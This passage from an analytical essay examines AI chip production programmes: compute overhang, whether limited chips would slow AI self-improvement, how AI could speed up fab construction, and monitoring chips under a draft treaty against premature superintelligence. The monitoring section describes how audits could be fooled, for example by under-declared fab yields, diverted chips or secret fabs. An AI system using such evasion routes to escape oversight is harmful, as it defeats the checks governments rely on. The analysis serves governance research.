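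One defender of the plan, who works on AI chips, replied in the LessWrong debate on *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions* that the danger comes from chips that pile up before anyone knows how to use them for advanced AI. He argued that if every new chip goes straight into an AI data centre, no unused stock builds up and developers see what each increase in scale does. He added that chips designed for today's models might not be able to run a very different kind of AI. Another defender argued that if weaker AI was already in wide use, the first AGI would have fewer easy ways to gain power.

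The reply about unused stock is right that steady expansion gives developers more warning, but chips already in use can also form an overhang. A company can move chips from serving users to AI research within days. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between the two in 2025, so it could roughly double its research computing without buying more chips.

The critics had a better argument, but it depends on whether progress toward AGI is limited by computing power or by algorithms. If AGI needs a fixed amount of computing power, extra chips bring it forward by as long as the world would otherwise have taken to make them. The world then has as many chips when AGI arrives as it would have had without the extra production, so the overhang is no larger. If AGI needs a better algorithm, extra chips accumulate until someone finds it, and the overhang grows.

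The model with steadily improving algorithms lies between these cases. For AGI arriving at the end of 2036, the programme brings the arrival forward by about two months and increases the world's computing power at that point by about a quarter. Subtracting the chips the programme displaces reduces that increase to about a tenth.

A commenter in the 2023 discussion defined overhang more broadly, to include the chips a developer could quickly buy. By that definition, an early arrival could mean a large overhang, because companies would not yet have spent all they could. That was a good objection in 2023, but it is weaker in late 2026, when AI companies are limited more by the supply of chips than by money.

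*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* says that a sudden rise in the money available for computing, or a moratorium on large training runs, could enlarge the overhang. The example programme is a case of the first, but a moratorium could matter much more. In the baseline, the world's stock of AI computing power grows from about 1.0 billion H100-equivalents at the end of 2030 to 4.2 billion at the end of 2033. If governments stopped large training runs for those three years but left the fabs running, developers would restart with about four times as much computing power.

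### Would a fixed supply of chips stop AI from improving its own software?

Better algorithms let the same chips run more automated researchers, which may then find still better algorithms. The usual objection to such a software-only singularity is that these researchers also need chips to test their ideas.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, set out when the objection would hold. Their model is:

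rate of improvement in algorithms = constant × (quality of algorithms)^φ × (research effort)^λ

A low φ means new ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve. λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. Research effort combines labour with compute for experiments, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, runaway progress with a fixed stock of chips requires φ + λ to exceed 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, runaway progress requires φ alone to exceed 1. They find that implausible, because human researchers could then have caused runaway progress without AI.

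The table shows how much research effort grows when better algorithms multiply the number of AI researchers but the compute for experiments stays the same. It gives compute the same weight as Tadepalli's formula does.

| How easily researchers can replace experiments | σ | Effort with 10 times the researchers | Effort with 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easily | 2.58 | 5.1 times | 41 times |
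| Moderately (Tadepalli's formula) | 1 | 3.5 times | 13 times |
| With difficulty | 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2.2 times |
| Not at all | 0 | No change | No change |

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu examined how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing became cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024. The companies used much more compute per employee, which gave a σ of 2.58. But frontier models also grew, so a realistic test of a new idea needed more compute each year. Counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute gave a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

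The evidence is too limited to choose between these results. It consists of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This implies that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

The two sides disagree mainly about how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size reliably predicts the full-size result, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful tests. In Whitfill and Wu's model, though, a one-time improvement like this doesn't remove the limit. To remove it, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small tests.

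#### Evidence from 2026

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) roughly calculates that AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. It estimates that the gain per point has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, based on how much engineers are reported to benefit from AI. So AI progress still seems to depend on growth in computing power or other inputs, but the gain per point has been rising and may soon reach 15%.

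A shortage of chips could also keep the gain low. The possible bottlenecks that Cunningham and colleagues list include compute for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold from a different model. He divides the research gain from an improvement in AI by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If this ratio is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of AI. In his simplest model, more compute speeds up progress without changing whether the ratio is above 1. However, he notes that limits on experiments can reduce the research gain from each improvement, so a severe chip shortage could still push the ratio below 1.

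In Burtsev's model, more chips also can't speed up this process without limit, because each new generation takes time. If the result is 1.5 and a generation takes six months, the effect of an improvement grows at most 2.25-fold a year. More chips would raise that limit only if they shortened the six months.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology: the same chips do more AI research, and AI takes over tasks that only humans could do before. The tasks that still need humans can hold up the rest of the research, which could limit progress even if chips were plentiful. The paper's model leaves out experiments, so we can't use it to tell whether they would limit progress more than the human tasks would.

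Anthropic's acceleration is the best real case so far, but METR and Tadepalli explain it differently, so the question remains open. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that algorithmic progress "tends to correlate with access to compute". He has seen more of the evidence than outsiders, but OpenAI has an interest in buying more chips. The companies with the most chips also tend to have the most researchers, so the correlation doesn't show which of the two matters more.

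A fixed chip supply would probably slow AI-driven software progress without stopping it. Wasting less compute may bring large gains at first, but the need to run experiments would later limit progress more.

### Can AI speed up chip production?

A second loop runs through hardware. AI could design better chips, raise the yields of existing fabs and help to build new ones. The research group Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which it describes as a rough note, estimates how far each kind of improvement could go:

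| Improvement | Room left before physical limits |
|---|---|
| Software | About 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | About 200 times with present methods, and about 10^6 in total |
| Chip production on Earth | About 10^5 times |

The last row is based on electricity. Forethought put AI chips' share of the world's electricity use at 0.1% to 0.3% and supposed that this share could rise a hundredfold. It also estimated that solar panels on Earth could capture about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now. Multiplying 100 by 3,000 gives 300,000.

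AI has already used some of that room. The AI chips in use at the end of 2025 needed about 30 gigawatts at full load, or nearly 1% of the world's electricity. The limit is still at least tens of thousands of times higher than today's use.

It is only a limit, and Forethought deliberately left out everything else that could slow the expansion. Reaching it with today's methods would take about 600,000 to 1.8 million EUV machines if chips last five years, compared with the roughly 755 the world will have at the end of 2030.

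Opinions on the speed differ more. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects rapid technical progress to lead to an "industrial explosion", in which industry expands faster and faster. It argues that delays of a few years between research and results would postpone this but not prevent it. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that work such as making better chips "cannot be sped up arbitrarily" and will hold back self-improvement. Both could be right, because even a slow loop can eventually produce a huge expansion. For a chip programme, the time each round of the loop takes matters most.

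| Stage of a new fab | Time now | What AI could do | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits and design | 14–20 months in the US | Prepare designs and applications in days | Official reviews, hearings and lawsuits |
| Building | 24 months in the US, 13 in Taiwan | Plan deliveries and crews; with robots, work through the night | Concrete, and getting the cleanroom clean |
| Machines | 12–18 months for delivery | Find faults, improve machine designs | Making mirrors, and expanding the factories that make them |
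| Process development | Several years | Choose better experiments, explain defects at once | 14–20 weeks for a wafer to pass through the fab |
| Increasing output | 1–2 years | Find the causes of low yield sooner | The same wait for wafers |

AI would help process development most. Engineers now get 13 to 19 full rounds of test wafers in five years. If better analysis halved the number of rounds they needed, development would take two and a half years instead of five. AI could save more time only by predicting results without making wafers, which is difficult because a change in one of thousands of steps can cause defects hundreds of steps later.

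AI and robots might bring a whole fab at an American site close to the programme's fast case, with full output about four years after the money is committed instead of six and a half or more. Saving another year seems possible, but building a new fab in a few months does not. Robots would help more with building fabs than with running them, because machines already move the wafers.

Lithography would remain the slower part unless AI also sped up ASML and its suppliers. Suppose ASML makes 110 EUV machines in 2030, and from 2031 AI helps it increase output by 60% a year, twice the growth it plans for 2027. By the end of 2035 the world would have about 3,500 machines, enough to make a terawatt of AI chips a year. If ASML kept making 110 machines a year, the world would have enough for about 370 gigawatts. So after five years, a very successful hardware loop would make chip production nearly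 three times what it would be with constant ASML output, far less than the roughly 100,000-fold increase that Forethought's limit allows.

#### Faster gains from existing fabs

AI can raise the output of existing fabs without waiting for construction. Raising yields from 70% to 85% would give 21% more chips from the same wafers. If better control also raised the average speed of EUV machines from 75 to 100 wafers an hour, the two gains together would increase chip output by 62%, more than the example programme does. The best fabs may have already made some of these gains, so 62% is an upper estimate for them.

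New chip designs can spread quickly too. When a finished design uses an existing manufacturing process, the first chips can ship about half a year after wafer production starts. OpenAI's finance chief, Friar, reports in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that the company's first chip for running models, Jalapeño, beat commercial systems on peak output per kilowatt in a public benchmark. She doesn't say that AI designed the chip, but the result shows that a more specialised design can do more work with the same power supply.

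If chip efficiency kept improving at the recent rate of 34% a year, achieving all of Forethought's 200-fold improvement would take about 18 years, or nine if AI doubled the pace. Every fab able to make the better designs would benefit, so fabs built before AI becomes good at chip design would be worth more afterwards.

### Monitoring chip production

Governments that wanted to slow AI would need to know where the chips are. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for this, to be led by the United States and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at MIRI, which believes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone.

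Their draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about 1/500 of the compute used to train Grok 4, and requires approval for those above 10^22 FLOP. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place outside monitored data centres. Running at full speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach the 10^24 limit. Inspectors would follow new chips from the fabs to make sure they all reached a monitored site.

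Monitoring is practical now because so few companies make the chips, the memory and the EUV machines. Barnett thinks new chips are considerably easier to track than those already sold. He expects tracking to become "substantially harder" if production spreads, and the spread to be difficult to reverse. But neither he nor Scher and colleagues estimate how many extra fabs would make monitoring fail.

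For inspectors, who builds the fabs probably matters more than how many there are. If TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix built the example programme's fabs, inspectors would have more buildings to visit but the same companies to deal with. Terafab would add a new company with all its production on one site, which is easy to guard. But inspectors could no longer compare one company's sales with another's purchases, particularly if SpaceX also kept the chips in its own data centres.

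New fabs are also harder to audit because their yields are low and change quickly. If a fab declared a yield of 50% when it was really 55%, it would have 10% more working chips than it reported. Inspectors who only counted wafers would not notice, so they would have to monitor testing and packaging as well.

Losing a small share of the chips would matter more as production grew. In the middle case, the chips the programme makes in 2034 are equivalent to about 850 million H100s. If one in a thousand went missing, whoever had them would have about half as much computing power as OpenAI used at the end of 2025.

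Tracking EUV machines would remain the best check on secret fabs. A fab making a gigawatt of AI chips a year needs three or four of them, and ASML knows where it has delivered and serviced each one. The programme wouldn't weaken this check unless it paid for a rival to ASML. China would weaken it much more if it managed to make many EUV machines of its own.

Even perfect monitoring would gradually become less effective as algorithms improved. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. In five years at the low estimate, or about 16 months at the high one, a training run of 10^24 FLOP could do what takes 243 times as much compute today. This is why the draft treaty also restricts AI research.

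If such an agreement broke down, a country with idle fabs could resume making chips much sooner than one that had to build fabs first. Governments that want to keep the option of a slowdown would therefore do best to settle inspection rights before a programme starts building, while it still needs their permits, grants and export licences.
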